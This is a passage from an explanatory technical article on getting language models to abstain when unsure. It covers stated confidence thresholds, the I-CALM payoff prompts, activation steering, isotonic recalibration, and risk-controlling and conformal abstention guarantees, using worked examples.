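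All four models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but mostly at the wrong level. DeepSeek came closest, but its decisions varied so much that it would still abstain almost 30% of the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 40%. GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Stricter thresholds didn't make the answers much more reliable. GPT-4o's accuracy when it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the threshold.

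Phase 3 tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma. The researchers found a direction in its activations that separated questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining from questions where the preference was weak. Shifting the activations from one end of this direction to the other lowered the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the answers. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because Gemma abstains whenever the abstention option has the highest probability, so shifting those probabilities is almost the same as changing the decision. The intervention also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, since accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

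### What the ratings added

The ten-class ratings from phase 1 helped predict when each model would abstain, beyond what token probabilities, question difficulty and topic predicted. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings raised pseudo-R², a measure of how well the predictions fit, from 0.15 to 0.22. Kumaran's related study of commitment found that such ratings predict a model's decisions better than they predict correctness, so the improved fit doesn't mean that the ratings led the model to abstain on the right questions.

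The ratings had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the token probabilities, but the researchers had corrected only the token probabilities, as in Kumaran's commitment study. Without correction, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.39 across the four models and were worse than the ratings in three of them. After isotonic regression, the ratings had an ECE of 0.001 to 0.032, lower than that of the corrected token probabilities in every model.

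AUROC matters more for abstention, and it was lower for the ratings (0.53 to 0.60) than for the token probabilities (0.63 to 0.75). GPT-4o answered 64% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, so after recalibration most of them must correspond to probabilities close to 0.64. A system that used these ratings and abstained below 0.7 would probably abstain on nearly every question, despite the excellent calibration.

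### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon tested stated confidence thresholds on 12 versions of four smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from successive stages of their training. The models gave short answers to questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' rule, which instructs the model to abstain when its confidence is below the threshold and states the credit for abstaining.

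At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

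A model that abstains on 91% of questions at every threshold could still be following the rule perfectly, if it assigned nearly all its answers less than an even chance of being right. Moon acknowledges this possibility, and such an estimate would be reasonable for some of the models. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions, and when forced to answer those, it got 32% right. But the ceiling can't explain the whole result. Four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

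Stronger evidence comes from individual questions. A model whose belief about an answer stays fixed should never decline at one threshold and then answer at a stricter one. Without the extra line, such reversals and similar inconsistencies affected an average of 13.5% of questions, and as many as 40% for one version.

Moon also removed the need for self-assessment by giving the model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, then asking whether to answer or abstain. Responses were scored on a scale where 0 means that the threshold has no effect and 1 means that the model switches between answering and abstaining exactly where the rule requires. The 12 versions averaged 0.037, compared with 0.182 when the prompt described the choice abstractly, without a question or answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when the prompt included real answers, yet its abstention on ordinary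 questions rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily do so when one of them is its own unstated estimate.

These results are compatible with *Causal Evidence*, which used much larger models, listed abstention as a numbered option, and spelled out in its prompt the steps of estimating confidence and comparing it with the threshold. For Gemma, the researchers had also selected a wording that worked. The studies suggest that a developer who states a threshold should test several values and check that abstention rises with them, because a high abstention rate at one threshold could come entirely from the wording.

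Training a model on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended, but adding the same line again undid its abstention.

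### Moving the threshold outside the model

Moon also tested letting software decide whether to answer or abstain. Each model gave its best answer to every question. In a new chat, the software prompted the model to say whether that answer was correct, read the token probabilities of "true" and "false", and corrected the result by isotonic regression. It gave the answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method with the stated rule and the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. The gain is the score per question minus the score for always abstaining, with 1 point for a correct answer and t for an abstention.

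| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stated rule | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| | Outside threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | Stated rule | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| | Outside threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | Stated rule | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| | Outside threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The outside threshold changes coverage as it should, and at 0.5 it is clearly better than the other method. At 0.75 the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 neither method does much better than abstaining on every question. Most of the advantage at 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions. Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage and found no clear difference in how well they selected which questions to answer.

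These results also depend on labels from the same mixture of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, the software answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining and 0.071 below the stated rule. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but it beat the stated rule by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. One would expect this asymmetry if accuracy is lower on PopQA. In the running example, if accuracy fell to 40% and the system kept answering every question it rated 5, it would lose about 72 points per 1,000 questions instead of earning 200.

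The score also depends on the number of labels. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, with a penalty of 3 points per error, the outside threshold lost 0.042 points per question when Moon used 100 labelled answers, but gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540. Without any correction, the loss was 0.887, so a few hundred labels were enough for almost all of the improvement.

### Announced payoffs and I-CALM

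I-CALM, the method Zong and colleagues were developing when they compared confidence scales, gives the model payoffs instead of a threshold. In the main version, the prompt lists 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The formula then gives a threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), again 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence rating and includes five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

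After every abstention, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. They scored each method by adding the share of wrong answers it withheld to the share of correct answers it gave, and subtracting 1. A perfect method scores 1, and one that abstains at random scores about 0. On PopQA, I-CALM scored 0.44 for GPT-5 mini, 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.49 for Llama 3 8B. A threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered the same number of questions, scored 0.48, 0.33 and 0.28. They report that I-CALM improved on the threshold by an average of 28.7%, but this combines a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

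The announced payoffs suggest another way to judge the results. Applying them to the reported coverage and error rates gives these average points per question:

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.34 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
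| I-CALM | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Always abstaining | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

I-CALM scores much better than asking the question alone, but with all three models it scores worse than never answering, because only 49% to 68% of its answers were right. Under its own payoffs, answering beats abstaining only when accuracy is above 70%. The instruction to admit uncertainty did better for GPT-5 mini, but it made Llama abstain on 99.8% of the questions. The threshold on stated confidence was at a disadvantage because it had to match I-CALM's coverage, whereas a developer could choose a stricter threshold.

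Asking for a confidence rating also affected whether the model answered. Without that request, GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM dropped from 56% to 25%, and its error rate when answering fell from 36% to 26%. Zong and colleagues treat this as excessive abstention, since the model withheld more correct answers, but its average score under the announced payoffs rose from 0.34 to 0.42 points per question. Which view is right depends on whether an abstention is really worth 0.4 points to the user.

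Tests with more extreme payoffs show that GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 moves that threshold from 0.70 to 0.994. The model hardly reacted, withholding 48% of its wrong answers with the smaller penalty and 47% with the larger one. When the reward for abstaining was 40 points, answering was never worthwhile, yet the model still gave 68% of its correct answers. It responded more to this change than to the larger penalty, so raising the reward for abstaining is a practical way to make a model more cautious, although the stated payoffs don't reliably indicate how cautious it will be.

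### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer may not know the payoffs but may have a limit to meet, for example that at most 20% of the answers given can be wrong. Choosing a cut whose observed error rate is just under 20% isn't enough, because the sample may have been lucky. Risk-controlling methods add a margin for this. Zong and colleagues describe one for stated confidence that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on a true error rate calculated from a sample. For a five-point rating, such a method can work as follows:

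1. Set the limit on errors, here 20%, and the acceptable chance of missing it, here 5%.
2. For each of the five possible cuts, count the labelled answers at or above it and how many of those are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on each cut's error rate that has at most a 1% chance of being too low. The chance that any of the five bounds is too low is then at most 5%.
4. Use the lowest cut whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, always abstain.

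In the running example, 60 of the 400 answers rated 5 are wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is just under 20%, so this cut passes. Including the 4s raises the observed error rate to 25%, which already exceeds the limit. With only 100 labelled answers in the same proportions, 6 of the 40 answers rated 5 would be wrong. The upper bound would then be about 33%, and the system would have to abstain on every question until the developer labelled more answers.

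The method guarantees that at least 95% of calibration sets drawn this way lead to a cut that meets the limit. The ratings don't need to be calibrated, or even to be probabilities, because the method uses only their order. If the ratings are uninformative, the guarantee still holds, but the system may answer very few questions.

A limit on the average error rate can admit answers that fall below the confidence threshold for a single answer. Suppose the payoffs imply a threshold of 0.7, and the method is therefore set to allow 30% of answers to be wrong. It would accept the 4s and 5s together, because their combined error rate is 25% and its upper bound is about 29%. That policy earns 133 points, while answering only the 5s would earn 200. The 4s lose points, but the 5s are reliable enough to keep the combined error rate under the limit.

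Conformal methods can limit a different quantity, the share of wrong answers that reach the user. The developer collects n wrong answers, sorts their ratings from lowest to highest, and finds the rating q in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the largest acceptable share and the brackets mean rounding up. The system answers only when the rating is above q. If a new wrong answer is like the old ones, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so its chance of landing above q is at most α. Yadkori and colleagues, whose work *Causal Evidence* cites, applied conformal abstention to language models using agreement between repeated samples.

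Tied ratings make the system's behavior change abruptly as α changes. The running example has 312 wrong answers, 60 of them rated 5. For an α of 20%, position 251 holds a 4, so the system gives only the answers rated 5 and lets through 19.2% of the wrong answers. For an α of 10%, position 282 holds a 5. No rating is higher, so the system never answers. It could meet the 10% limit by giving a random half of the answers rated 5, but users with equally good answers would then be treated differently by chance. Ranking the tied answers by their token probabilities would be better if those probabilities add information beyond the rating. The developer would have to rank them before choosing the cut, so that calibration and new answers go through the same procedure.

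Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. When they don't, one guarantee can fail while the other holds. Suppose the questions get harder and accuracy falls to 40%, while correct and wrong answers each keep their usual mix of ratings. About 37% of the answers rated 5 will then be wrong, nearly double the 20% limit. The conformal limit still holds, because 19.2% of wrong answers are still rated 5. If the model also becomes more confident in its mistakes, as it might on questions that invite a common misconception, the conformal limit can fail too.
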